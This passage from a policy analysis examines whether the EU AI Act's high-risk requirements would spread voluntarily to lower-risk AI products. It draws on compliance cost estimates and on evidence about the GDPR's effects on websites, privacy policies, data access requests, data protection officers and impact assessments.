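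Some much larger estimates mostly reflect organisation-wide costs. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A 2021 paper by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concluded that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote that paper, defended counting the quality management system, while Commission staff called this "misleading" because most AI companies already have one. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that only a company without any such system would pay the full amount, and that costs fall for later products. The lobby group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) still cites up to €319,000 at the start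 and €150,000 a year for a small or medium-sized firm, attributing these figures to the Commission.

This dispute matters a lot to a small company deciding whether to sell high-risk AI. It matters much less for spread, because a company with a CV tool pays for the quality management system whether or not it also covers the summariser. Spread depends on how much work remains for each further product, which can still be substantial. In a case that Renda and colleagues took from the medical device industry, a company with 100 employees would spend €10,000–30,000 on documentation for each product, on top of the cost of the quality management system.

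Two recent developments could change c. The first is simplified documentation, which the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the Omnibus proposal, estimates would save a small mid-cap, a company somewhat larger than an SME, about €2,000 per high-risk system. The final law simplified these duties for SMEs and small mid-caps, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The second is the delay to harmonised standards, the European technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. The Commission's document estimates that costs would be 34% higher without these standards, which would raise the example's c to about €40,000. That estimate is based on a survey in which 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the average appears to count them as expecting no increase. Excluding those respondents, the average increase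 would be about 57%.

In the example, the whole set of requirements would not spread even at the lowest of these estimates. With c at €18,700, the extra cost is still more than twice the gain, and p would have to reach about 7% for that to change. Compliance software could lower c further, but it could also make sorting cheaper, which would weaken the case for uniform compliance.

If the bundle brought in €3,500, the official estimates suggest that whether it covered its cost would depend on what it included. Renda and colleagues put documents and record-keeping at €4,390 per system, or about €2,800 after their average deduction, so a bundle of those two would cover its cost. Adding the information that deployers of high-risk systems must receive raises the cost to about €8,000, or €5,100 after the deduction, which is more than the bundle would bring in. But these estimates are for documentation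 that satisfies the law, and a company that documents its summariser voluntarily can write only two pages.

The evidence on the other quantities is weaker. For h, the European Commission still assumes that the requirements affect 5–15% of AI systems, but a market-wide average is a poor guide to any one company. Nobody seems to have measured p. The Omnibus has probably lowered it for AI in products. The legislators wrote in the recitals, published on EUR-Lex, that the old definition of a safety component was not clear enough for providers to determine whether their systems qualified. A clearer definition leaves fewer borderline systems, so companies have less reason to treat a system strictly as a precaution.

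### Which requirements are cheap to reuse

A company considering whether to extend part of the strict regime needs to know which parts it can reuse. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, splits Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into single obligations, using the Act's paragraphs and points and words such as "shall" to separate them. After excluding permissions, duties on public bodies and other statements that require nothing of companies, it lists 87 requirements. Four AI engineers and researchers independently sorted these into three types. They classed 27 as directly addressing risks specific to AI, such as biased data, 40 as requiring a process and 20 as requiring documentation.

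The table lists these counts beside the 2021 cost estimates. The match is approximate because the estimates predate the Act's final text and include no separate figure for risk management.

| Requirements | AI risk | Process | Documentation | Estimated cost per system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management (Article 9) | 0 | 18 | 0 | No separate estimate |
| Data governance (Article 10) | 11 | 7 | 1 | €2,763 |
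| Technical documentation and logging (Articles 11 and 12) | 0 | 10 | 4 | €4,390 |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | 2 | 0 | 14 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 8 | 4 | 0 | €7,764 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 6 | 1 | 1 | €10,733 |
| Total | 27 | 40 | 20 | €29,277 |

Reusing most of the strict regime would probably not be cheap, even though more than two thirds of its requirements concern processes or documentation. Human oversight and Article 15 account for 20 of the 87 requirements but 63% of the estimated cost. Articles 11 to 13 contain 30 requirements and account for 27%.

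In theory, process requirements are the easiest to reuse. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the risk management duties resemble ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in any organisation. The company can write one procedure for identifying and reducing risks and apply it to everything it makes. Writing the procedure is part of F, but someone still has to work through the summariser's risks, and that time is part of c. This should take less time than it does for the CV tool because less can go wrong. Logging is also cheap to extend if the products share a logging service.

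Reusing documentation saves a company only some of the work. The instructions for a high-risk system must include the provider's contact details, which the company can copy from one product to the next. They must also describe the system's accuracy and limitations, which the company can't copy. A template shows what to cover, but someone still has to test the summariser to find out how accurate it is and what its limitations are.

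Requirements that address AI risks directly tend to need work specific to each system. A reviewer can check a ranking of applicants against their CVs, but checking a meeting summary requires the recording or a memory of the meeting. The company would therefore have to design human oversight separately for each product. It could reuse some of its robustness work if both products run on the same model, although good results on CVs don't guarantee good results on a noisy recording.

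If cost decides which requirements spread, lower-risk systems will get files, logs and risk procedures well before they get serious oversight or robustness testing. The spread would then be less valuable than a count of adopted requirements suggests. It would still have some value, because logs help engineers find out why a summary went wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues see an indirect link between logging and AI risks for this reason. Their categories also involve some judgement. The four raters worked at the same institution and agreed least about which requirements address AI risks, so lawyers might classify the requirements differently.

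Data governance is an exception. Its article contains more of the AI-risk requirements than any other, yet it has the lowest cost estimate, below the €3,500 that the bundle brings in. The low estimate is hard to reconcile with Engler's doubts about whether developers would take the same care with data in systems the Act doesn't cover. The mismatch may arise because the estimate is for an average system from 2021, when it was unclear how many companies would build on models trained by others. A company that buys its language model from an outside developer may have little training data of its own to check, and it usually cannot inspect the developer's.

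## What happened outside the GDPR's reach after 2018

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, gives people rights over their data, such as seeing it or having it deleted, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR is probably the best-measured case of strict rules affecting people outside their scope. It took effect on a single day, so researchers can compare practice before and after. Anyone can also check some of a company's practices by loading its website and recording which other companies it contacts, reading its privacy policy, or asking for a copy of their data. The group outside the law is fairly clear, because the GDPR generally does not apply when neither the company nor the user is in the EU. An American who reads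 an American news site has no GDPR rights there, so if the site began to protect that reader better in May 2018, the rules may have spread.

In a review of the economic research on the GDPR, Johnson (2024) reports that global firms do extend their compliance work worldwide and that consumers outside the EU benefit. The main studies seem to contradict each other on how often firms do this, largely because they counted different things.

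### Websites cut some of their outside connections

A news page usually contacts other companies' servers for advertisements, visitor statistics or videos. Each request can include personal data, and many of the servers set a cookie that lets them recognise the browser later. Under the GDPR, a website can be jointly liable for what these companies do with the data, so using fewer of them can lower its legal risk.

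*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked 110,706 websites from 12 months before the GDPR began to apply until 6 months after. It used a public archive that loads each homepage about twice a month, and counted the outside domains that each page contacted (15.6 on average) and those that set a cookie (6.7). It grouped the sites by the owner's location and by whether they had an EU audience, inferred from domain endings, languages and traffic rankings. About 62% of the sites had neither an owner nor an audience in the EU, so the law did not bind them. The study then estimated how much each group's counts jumped at the start date, allowing for the trends before and after.

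| Owner and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains | Domains that set cookies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU owner, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU owner, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Owner elsewhere, EU audience | Yes, for users in the EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Owner and audience elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites that the GDPR did not bind reacted a little under a third as strongly as purely European ones. This is a small change in absolute terms, since 2.2% of 15 outside connections is about a third of one connection.

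The change was also partly temporary. The number of outside connections had been growing for many years and soon returned to that trend. By November 2018, the unbound sites contacted far more domains than they had just before the GDPR. The decline in cookies lasted longer, but only on sites that the law bound. On the unbound sites, the number of cookie-setting domains was back at its earlier level by October. The number of these domains then fell again in all four groups, but this may have little to do with the GDPR, because Apple's and Mozilla's browsers began to block tracking cookies around the same time.

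Peukert and colleagues are cautious about claiming cause and effect, since a law with worldwide reach leaves no unaffected group of websites for comparison. Still, some of their checks make the GDPR the most likely explanation. Piracy sites, which had little reason to care about a new EU law, showed no significant change. Connections to Facebook fell much more after the GDPR began to apply than after the Cambridge Analytica scandal two months earlier, when the public learned that Facebook users' data had been misused on a large scale.

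The reasons an unbound site would react at all are less clear. Peukert and colleagues suggest that firms save money by running one version of a service, prepare for similar laws at home, or want to be ready to enter the EU market. The saving cannot explain much here, because a site with no European users needs only one version anyway. Some owners may also have thought the law did bind them. Its territorial scope was unclear in 2018, and a site that looks purely American in the data may still have had some European readers. If some owners did think they were bound, part of the 2.2% reflects caution about an unclear law.

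The sites with an owner outside the EU and an audience inside it are more informative about companies that face both strict and light rules. Peukert and colleagues count these sites as bound by the GDPR, which is correct for their European visitors. But the archive's computers are in California, and the GDPR does not cover a Californian's visit to an American site, even if the site also has readers in Germany. The 4.5% fall on these sites therefore looks like spread, because the owners had to protect only their European visitors but gave visitors from California some of the same protection. Data from a browser plug-in that distinguishes US from EU users also show fewer connections for both groups.

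The fall on these sites was about twice as large as on sites with no EU audience, although the two groups may differ in other ways. A similar comparison would be useful for AI, between companies that have some high-risk systems and companies that have none. Websites can still tell their visitors apart, however. Frankenreiter cites work by Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues, who found that many sites use cookies differently for visitors from the EU and from elsewhere.

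Some of the change may have come from suppliers rather than site owners. If an analytics supplier stops setting cookies, the count falls on every site that uses it, even if the owners do nothing. Suppliers did change their practices after the GDPR, becoming more likely to disclose in their own policies that they collect and share personal data. But owners seem to have been selective too, because suppliers that had already disclosed collecting personal data lost about 6% of their connections, while others lost none on average.

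Most of the reduction came from less popular sites, not from the 599 in the sample that ranked among the world's thousand most visited. This fits the idea that a second version of a site has a fixed cost, which a small site can avoid by removing a tracker for everyone.

### Google, Facebook and the services that split their users

In spring 2018, Google and Facebook announced privacy changes that they said would bring them into line with the GDPR, and they applied the new policies to users everywhere. Writers on the Brussels effect have cited these changes ever since as proof that global companies find it too costly to treat Europeans differently.

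Even Facebook, however, did not always treat users the same way when it gave them the same wording. The company said in April 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. Frankenreiter recounts that users in the EU did have to turn it on, but for many Americans the feature was on automatically. This was part of the alleged misconduct behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. Before the GDPR began to apply, Facebook also switched the provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to a US company. Some commentators thought it did this to keep those users from enforcing GDPR rights.

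Other large companies openly gave European and American users different privacy policies. Until May 2018, Amazon's American, British and German sites had essentially the same policy. On 22 May, three days before the GDPR began to apply, Amazon changed the European policies but not the American one. WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook, published a new policy on its German site in April 2018 but didn't change its American one until January 2020. Since Facebook used the same policy in both regions for another of its services, technical barriers can hardly explain the difference at WhatsApp.

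Frankenreiter wrote in ProMarket, the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the Google and Facebook roll-outs were "outliers, not the norm". He pointed out that Facebook was in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica crisis and may have wanted to calm users and regulators.

His evidence comes from the privacy policies of 693 websites, which he tracked weekly from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular American sites run by companies outside the EU, and the rest served German and British users. Between April and July 2018, 37% of the American sites added no new text to their policies, and only 18% rewrote them as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did. Their average policy grew by 17%, compared with 60% on the European sites. Among 67 services with separate American and European sites, 33 added noticeably more new text to the European policy.

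A longer policy does not necessarily give anyone more rights, so Frankenreiter also had a random sample coded by hand. It contained two policies from each of 150 American and 96 European sites, one from before the GDPR and one from October 2018. The coding covered nine things that the GDPR requires of a policy: seven users' rights, such as having data deleted, and two items about the legal basis for collecting data. A policy could promise each item to everyone, to nobody or only to Europeans.

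In October 2018 the European sites promised an average of 6.1 of the nine items, up from 1.6 in April. The American sites promised an average of 3.0 to their European users and 1.2 to their American users, and 58 of the 150 American sites (39%) favoured Europeans. Frankenreiter's claim that most US services treat the two groups differently is true only of the services in the sample that strengthened their policies after the GDPR.

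Many of the other 61% of sites treated everyone equally but promised little to anyone. Fifty-two of the 150 sites promised Europeans more than half of the nine items, but only 10 promised Americans more than half, so American users rarely got the full set of European rights. Over those six months, 44 sites strengthened their promises to Americans and 10 weakened them.

### One policy with two sets of rights

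Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared the privacy policies that 177 firms showed to users in the US and in the EU, and 75% of the firms used the same policy for both.

A shared policy can still reserve rights for Europeans, as Pinterest's did. The policy on its American site told users how to access, correct or delete their data, but introduced these rights with the words "If you're an EEA user". (The EEA, or European Economic Area, is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.) Counting shared policies would therefore miss a difference in treatment that counting rights would reveal.

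Companies can also easily add such a reservation later. Under Airbnb's American policy in April 2018, users could ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019, Airbnb changed the policy so that users could request deletion "in certain jurisdictions". Adding those three words withdrew the promise from most of the world while keeping a single policy for everyone.

The 75% is therefore good evidence that firms prefer to maintain one document, but weaker evidence that they give everyone the same protection. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also looked beyond the wording. In NYU Law's interview *Catching Spills*, they said that terms were more likely to spread if they were cheaper to comply with. Davis added that many policies for US users still fall short of the GDPR, and that compliance is imperfect even in the EU.

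The two studies differ more seriously on why rules spread. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their results consistent with the usual cost explanation. Frankenreiter tested that explanation on the 70 American sites in his sample that had strengthened their policies. If the cost of separating users were decisive, small sites and sites with a large share of European users should be more likely to treat all users equally.

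Frankenreiter found neither pattern. The share of European users made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. In his model, an online shop with 22 million monthly visits has about a 24% chance of treating everyone alike, and one with 113 million has about a 40% chance. For a dating site with 22 million visits, the chance is 81%. Dating sites probably find it no harder than other sites to tell Americans from Europeans, but their users have good reason to care about privacy. Frankenreiter concludes that customer demand matters, and suggests that the largest services may also have wanted to persuade American regulators that no new law was needed.

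Seventy websites are too few to rule out a modest role for costs. But the two findings are compatible if the cost of writing a second policy is considered separately from the cost of extending rights to Americans. Using one policy saves lawyers' time, and the company doesn't have to decide which version to show. Giving Americans a right to deletion costs money whenever one of them uses it, while adding a clause that limits the right to Europeans costs almost nothing. A company trying to keep costs down would therefore do what Pinterest did and publish one policy that limits the right to Europeans.

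Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that the strongest predictor of spread was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU, such as an office. They suggest that compliance professionals carry norms and expertise across borders within a firm. In the NYU Law interview, Marotta-Wurgler said the GDPR becomes a bigger concern for an American branch once colleagues in Europe insist it is important.

They found no support for another explanation, that firms follow the GDPR in their American policies because they fear punishment if those policies are somehow applied to people in the EU. An office in Europe could still matter for legal reasons, because the GDPR covers data that a company handles in the context of the activities of its EU establishment, wherever the user is. Frankenreiter notes that the limits of this rule are unsettled but doubts that the EU's Court of Justice would extend it to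 cases where the user, the headquarters and the business units involved are all outside the EU. A cautious lawyer might not rely on that, so the link between European offices and the GDPR's spread could reflect legal caution as well as professional norms.

### How companies answered Canadians

*Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people try to use a right, which neither text nor web traffic shows. The researchers tested this in Canada, where the federal privacy law stayed the same while the EU's changed. In April and May 2018, as companies made their final preparations for the GDPR, 17 participants in Canada and the EU sent 80 requests for their own personal data to airlines and social media companies. The researchers analysed 76, which went to 35 companies.

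Twenty companies received requests from both Europe and Canada, and 12 of them gave the same or a very similar answer to both. Of the other eight, four were more helpful to the European and four to the Canadian. Microsoft sent a log of internet addresses to a European but not to a Canadian, and Google did the reverse. The researchers attribute such differences to the individual employee who handled the request. Overall, 14 of the 44 Canadian requests and 13 of the 32 European ones got an answer the researchers classed as facilitative, meaning reasonably timely and complete.

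Mahieu and colleagues compared their 2018 results with studies from 2013, because equal treatment in 2018 doesn't show that the GDPR caused it. They estimated a 91% probability that answers had improved where EU law applied and an 82% probability where it did not, after accounting for each company's sector and location and the participant's persistence. They interpret the second figure as a Brussels effect, but it leaves almost a one-in-five chance that answers did not improve. It also relies on a 2013 baseline of only 11 Canadian requests, all to social media companies, of which one got a facilitative answer. Other causes could also have affected the results over those five years. Many social media companies now let users download their data directly, which the researchers think may be a key reason for the better results. Once a company has built such a tool for Europeans, it costs little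 to let Canadians use it.

Canadian law had already given people a right to see their data, so the companies were obeying Canadian law somewhat better than before, not extending a European right to Canadians. This probably explains much of the contrast with the American privacy policies. Most Americans had no comparable right, and a company could lawfully offer it only to Europeans.

Mahieu and colleagues argue that stronger enforcement was the main cause of the improvement. Europeans had a very similar right of access under the previous EU law, but the highest possible fines were then about €600,000, and Canada's privacy commissioner could not impose fines at all. The biggest change in 2018 was to the penalties. The argument is plausible, but the higher fines came with a great deal of publicity and legal advice, and the study cannot separate their effects. The argument also fits the finding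 that fear of sanctions does not explain American privacy policies. A company may build a good process for Europeans because of the fines, then decide for other reasons whether to let everyone else use it.

### From places to levels of risk

These studies all compare people in different places, so they are better evidence of whether rules spread across borders than of whether rules spread from a CV tool to a meeting summariser.

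A health data leak harms an American about as much as a German, so it makes sense to protect both in the same way. But an AI safeguard usually achieves less in a summariser than in a CV-screening tool, and customers have less reason to pay for it.

The kind of work also differs. Websites responded to the GDPR partly by removing things, and removing a tracker for everyone is no harder than removing it only for Europeans. The requirements for high-risk AI mostly make a company add things, such as tests, logs and documentation, and it would have to repeat much of that work for the summariser. The 75% of firms with a shared privacy policy are a poor guide for the same reason, because a shared policy describes one service to two audiences, while the technical file for a CV tool describes a different system from the summariser.

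The closest AI equivalent of a shared privacy policy is probably a company-wide policy on responsible AI, which could easily have the same weakness as Pinterest's. It might cover every system but require human oversight and bias tests only "for high-risk systems", in which case the strict rules would not have spread. Measuring spread therefore requires checking which safeguards each system actually gets, rather than how many systems the policy mentions.

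Some of the mechanisms do not depend on geography and seem likely to carry over to lower-risk AI systems. When a supplier changes its product, the change reaches many customers at once. This may have happened with cookies, and it could happen with language models and logging software. Tools that a company has already built, like the data downloads that Canadians could use, also take little work to extend. The effect of EU offices could carry over too, if it arises because experts influence their colleagues, since the CV tool's compliance staff may well work more closely with the summariser's developers than a lawyer in Dublin does with a team in California.

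The evidence from dating sites suggests that whether strict rules spread to lower-risk AI systems will depend on what customers worry about. Law firms, for instance, might want strict safeguards in a meeting summariser because their conversations are confidential, whatever risk category the Act puts the summariser in.

The GDPR record is also a reason to measure voluntary spread more than once. Websites not bound by the GDPR had more outside connections six months after the law began to apply than just before it, and Airbnb narrowed its promise within nine months. A survey of lower-risk AI in early 2028, soon after the first high-risk duties begin, could find substantial spread that later disappears.

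The GDPR itself contains a closer parallel to the AI Act's risk categories. Some of its duties, such as carrying out an impact assessment, apply only when the use of personal data is likely to be risky, so a company in the EU can face the strict rule for one project and not for another.

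## Impact assessments and privacy by design beyond where the GDPR requires them

Suppose a retailer in the EU keeps a mailing list and wants to track shoppers in its stores by their phone signals. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for the tracking but probably not for the mailing list. If the retailer assessed the mailing list too, a strict rule would have spread to a lower-risk activity within the same company.

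### Three duties that vary with risk

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Before the use starts, the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must describe the planned use, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures to address them. This resembles the risk management that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

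Article 37 requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator. *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators work together, lists three kinds of organisation that must appoint one: public bodies (except courts acting as courts), organisations whose core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, and those whose core activities involve large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records. National law can add to these cases, as Germany's does.

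Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires every controller to put data protection principles into practice, such as collecting no more data than necessary. How much a controller must do depends on the risk, the cost and the state of the art. If the retailer stops asking mailing-list subscribers for their date of birth, it is complying with Article 25 rather than acting voluntarily. The AI Act has no general duty of this kind for lower-risk systems.

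### Officers whom no law requires

Three surveys give some idea of how many data protection officers were appointed where the law did not require one. National regulators ran the largest in 2023. The other two covered France. DGEFP's *Etude RGPD* (2020) was a study for the labour ministry, and *Évolution de la fonction de Délégué à la Protection des Données* (2022) came from Afpa, the national adult training agency.

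| Survey | Size of the group | Answers | Share with no legal duty to appoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDPB, 2023 | 61,962 organisations and officers contacted | 17,490 (28%) | About 14% |
| DGEFP, 2020 | About 21,000 officers contacted | 1,660 (8%), of whom 1,100 answered this question | 28% |
| Afpa, 2021 | 28,810 registered officers | 1,811 (6%) | Up to 29% |

The real measure of voluntary spread would be the proportion of exempt organisations that appoint an officer, and none of these shares measures that. The French surveys covered only registered officers, and several regulators in the European survey, including the Belgian, Dutch and Spanish ones, wrote to the officers registered with them. Exempt organisations without an officer therefore had little chance of being surveyed. One regulator also processed 10,257 of the 17,490 European answers, so the 14% may mostly describe a single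 country.

The missing proportion can still be estimated, though very roughly. The EDPB cites research by the privacy professionals' association IAPP showing that more than 700,000 organisations in the European Economic Area had registered a data protection officer by 2023. If 14–29% of them had no duty to do so, about 100,000–200,000 appointments were voluntary. *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, puts the number of EU businesses at 30 million. On these figures, fewer than one business in a hundred has an officer without having to. Many of the 30 million are tiny and hardly use personal data, so the share among larger exempt firms is probably higher, but full voluntary adoption looks rare.

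In the 2020 French survey, 14.9% of data protection officers worked where an appointment was strongly advised but not obligatory, and 12.8% where the organisation had chosen freely to appoint one. Official encouragement may therefore matter about as much as an organisation's own wishes. This is mildly good news for the AI Act's codes of conduct, which also depend on encouragement.

Companies may also appoint data protection officers to attract customers. *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025), a study by the French data protection regulator, CNIL, found that 42% of officers thought having an officer helped their company win tenders, rising to 50% among those whom their companies regularly consulted. The study surveyed 3,625 officers, whether or not their appointment was mandatory, and interviewed ten whom a professional association had put forward. Officers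 have an interest in believing that they bring in business, and the study did not compare their companies' results with those of companies without an officer. If buyers do reward the appointment, some of the spread that looks voluntary is closer to being imposed by buyers.

An appointment is also weak evidence of how much work follows. Afpa found that 55% of officers employed by one organisation or shared between several spent a quarter of their working time or less on the role. Even where the law requires an officer, the rest of the organisation may leave data protection to that one person. *Data protection in practice* (2023), a study of such organisations by the Swedish regulator IMY, found that fewer than half of the officers thought their organisation worked continually and systematically on data protection.

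### Why a firm might avoid the title

A firm that wants only some of what a data protection officer provides has a good reason not to give anyone that title. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)*, which the EU's regulators issued before the GDPR applied and later endorsed, apply Articles 37 to 39 to a voluntary officer "as if the designation had been mandatory". The firm must give the officer enough resources, a direct reporting line to top management and freedom from instructions about how to do the job. It must also publish the officer's contact details and make sure that the officer's other work creates no conflict of interest.

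A 40-person firm might want its head of IT to spend half a day a week on privacy. If it makes her the data protection officer, it takes on all these obligations and may immediately breach one of them, because she would be checking her own decisions. The Article 29 Working Party expressly allows the firm to avoid these obligations by calling her the privacy coordinator instead, as long as it makes clear to everyone that she is not a data protection officer in the legal sense.

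CIPL (2016), an industry-backed think tank, wanted regulators to encourage organisations not required to appoint a data protection officer to appoint one anyway, or to give an employee an equivalent role. It accepted that anyone with the official title would have to meet the full requirements. The Law Society of Ireland advises organisations not to use the title for other compliance staff, and recommends that those deciding against an officer write down their reasons.

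The rule protects the title so that people who contact a data protection officer can expect someone independent, but it also prevents an exempt firm from adopting only part of the official role. Firms that want a lighter version will probably use another title, such as privacy coordinator. Privacy coordinators could easily outnumber voluntary data protection officers, but they don't appear in the regulators' registers, so surveys of registered officers can't show whether they do.

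### Impact assessments below the threshold

Some regulators recommend impact assessments for projects that don't legally need them. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has described an assessment as good practice for any major project that uses personal data. Organisations often begin with a screening assessment, a short form with questions about things like sensitive data, children or monitoring. If the answers suggest a high risk, they carry out a full assessment.

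Much of screening is part of complying with Article 35, even though it resembles a light version of the strict duty, because the retailer can't know that its mailing list falls below the threshold without checking. In the cost formula for AI systems, this work belongs under s, the cost of sorting. Screening becomes voluntary spread when the retailer finds a moderate risk, concludes that a full assessment isn't required, and reduces the risk anyway.

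It is unclear how often controllers carry out impact assessments that the GDPR doesn't require. They don't have to publish their assessments, and regulators normally have no reason to see one for a low-risk project. There is therefore much less evidence on voluntary assessments than on data protection officers.

In noyb's survey, 43% of professionals at companies with fewer than 250 employees said they spent more than 20% of their time on the records that controllers keep of how they use data. Since the GDPR partly exempts companies of that size, noyb concluded that companies keep records even when they don't have to. This is weak evidence of voluntary spread, because the exemption at the time did not cover data use that was more than occasional. Almost any company with a payroll uses personal data regularly, so many of these companies were probably required to keep the records. The respondents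 also overestimated their hours so badly that noyb treated only the relative amounts as meaningful.

In the same survey, about 82% of professionals working for controllers said that current risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. They also associated impact assessments with a lot of work and limited protection for the people concerned. noyb recruited respondents through its own newsletter and social media, received 1,190 responses and analysed 510 of them, mostly from people at organisations with at least 500 employees. It acknowledges that the respondents do not represent controllers in general. An assessment that is certain to end in approval could still lead an organisation to fix some problems, but the survey offers little evidence that assessments often stop bad projects.

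Other surveys suggest that assessments get less attention than paperwork. In 2020, French officers estimated that they spent 18% of their time on mapping data uses and building the register, and 5% on their first impact assessments. Only 44% considered their first assessment a success, although some of the others may have had no high-risk project to assess. Across Europe, the EDPB found that monitoring impact assessments was the legally required task that organisations least often gave their officers. The median share given this task was 70% across countries, and the lowest was 31%. About 36% of officers drafted or carried out assessments themselves, so they were checking their own work.

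If organisations often treat a mandatory assessment as a formality, a voluntary one that no regulator will read could easily be worse. But an organisation that volunteers may do so because it wants to know the risks. The surveys don't separate organisations that had to do an assessment from those that volunteered, so they can't show whether voluntary assessments are better or worse.

### Privacy by design in software and on paper

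A change in engineering alters what happens to people's data, whereas a new document only describes it. Shoppers have more privacy if the retailer's tracking system deletes each phone signal after an hour, but not if the retailer just adds a paragraph about deletion to its policy while the system keeps the signals for years.

Article 25 covers every controller, so it gives some idea of what a light, proportionate legal duty achieves. In DGEFP's 2020 French survey, officers rated how important six issues were to their organisations, and privacy by design came last. Some 37% of officers said it had little or no importance, compared with 11% for cybersecurity. The GDPR had then applied for almost two years, so the legal duty alone had not made privacy by design a priority. These ratings measure attitudes, though, and some organisations may have built software carefully without using the term.

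Organisations seem readier to change their systems when they themselves benefit. According to the UK government's *Impact of GDPR on cyber security outcomes*, most organisations had introduced new or improved technical controls and policies compared with three years earlier, and had increased their security spending. A data breach hurts the company as well as its customers, which noyb considers the reason controllers complain less about the security duty than about other duties. However, fear of hackers could have led to much of the same spending without the GDPR.

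Savings can have a similar effect. One officer told the CNIL that complying with the GDPR had saved €400,000 in server costs at a company with revenue of €150 million. The CNIL attributes such savings to the GDPR's limits on how much data companies collect and how long they keep it. Lower costs would give a company a reason to delete unneeded data even where no regulator was likely to check. The figure comes from one company, but the mechanism is plausible, and deleting data changes the system itself.

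It is much less clear what motivates the developers who have to build privacy into software. Most of this evidence comes from officers and managers rather than from developers or their code, so it can't show whether the law, better tools or demanding customers led to a particular change.

### Light versions for lower-risk AI

The experience with data protection officers suggests that lighter versions of a strict duty may spread further than the duty itself. Few exempt businesses seem to appoint a full officer, while a part-time coordinator costs little and brings no extra legal obligations. But this is an inference from costs and legal advice, since there is little data on how many businesses have coordinators.

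The AI Act makes it easier to adopt light versions openly, because a company that voluntarily follows one high-risk requirement for its meeting summariser doesn't have to follow the rest. In the earlier cost example, documentation and logging paid for themselves only because the company could leave out the more expensive requirements. Under a rule like the one for voluntary officers, the company couldn't have left those out, and it would probably have applied none of the requirements to the summariser.

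CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026) provides some early evidence from a questionnaire that 2,390 French data protection officers answered in November 2025. Among organisations that used or planned to use AI, 32% had run awareness activities for staff or adopted a charter on using AI well. Only 19% had a formal AI strategy or policy, and 20% had an ethics committee or similar body. This fits the idea that the easiest measures spread first. But some of the awareness activities may have been run to comply with the AI Act's literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025.

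Data protection officers could apply stricter practices to lower-risk AI. In the same group of organisations, 58% of officers were always or often involved in AI projects, and 71% wanted their role to extend to compliance with the AI Act, which does not mention data protection officers. However, only 27% said that they knew the Act well, and only 31% of the organisations were prepared for it or preparing. The GDPR also gives officers a reason to be involved whatever the AI Act requires, because 58% said that their organisation's AI systems processed personal data. An officer who asks how long a meeting summariser keeps its recordings is doing ordinary data protection work. Requests for accuracy tests or a way to correct the summaries would be better evidence that the high-risk rules are spreading, but the CNIL's figures on involvement don't distinguish between the two kinds of work.

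## Compliance software and shared documentation

A data protection officer who wants to ask the same questions about every AI system will eventually put them in a form, and that form will probably become part of compliance software. The software could then apply strict rules to a low-risk system, such as a meeting summariser, without anyone deciding that the system needs them.

To meet the high-risk duties, the company with the CV tool might buy a governance platform, which stores the required technical file, risk assessment and test records and prompts staff to update them. The head of compliance would want a complete list of the company's AI, so the company would add the summariser too. By default, the platform would open the same form for both products, with fields for an owner, a purpose, data sources, known risks and a review date. It would copy in what the company had already entered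 about the shared language model, and the summariser's product manager would fill in the rest in an afternoon. This would lower c, the cost of treating one more system strictly in the earlier formula.

Companies do reuse compliance tools in this way. IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites the IAPP-FTI *Privacy and AI Governance Report*, a survey in which more than half of respondents who were designing AI governance built it on a privacy programme, and more than 40% used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. There is less evidence on platforms, which no independent survey seems to have counted. According to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, but that could mean anything from a committee to a full platform. IAPP published that report with Credo AI, which sells governance software.

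A platform also helps only with systems that someone enters into it. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI. Many everyday uses probably never get recorded in an inventory.

### One inventory, two sets of questions

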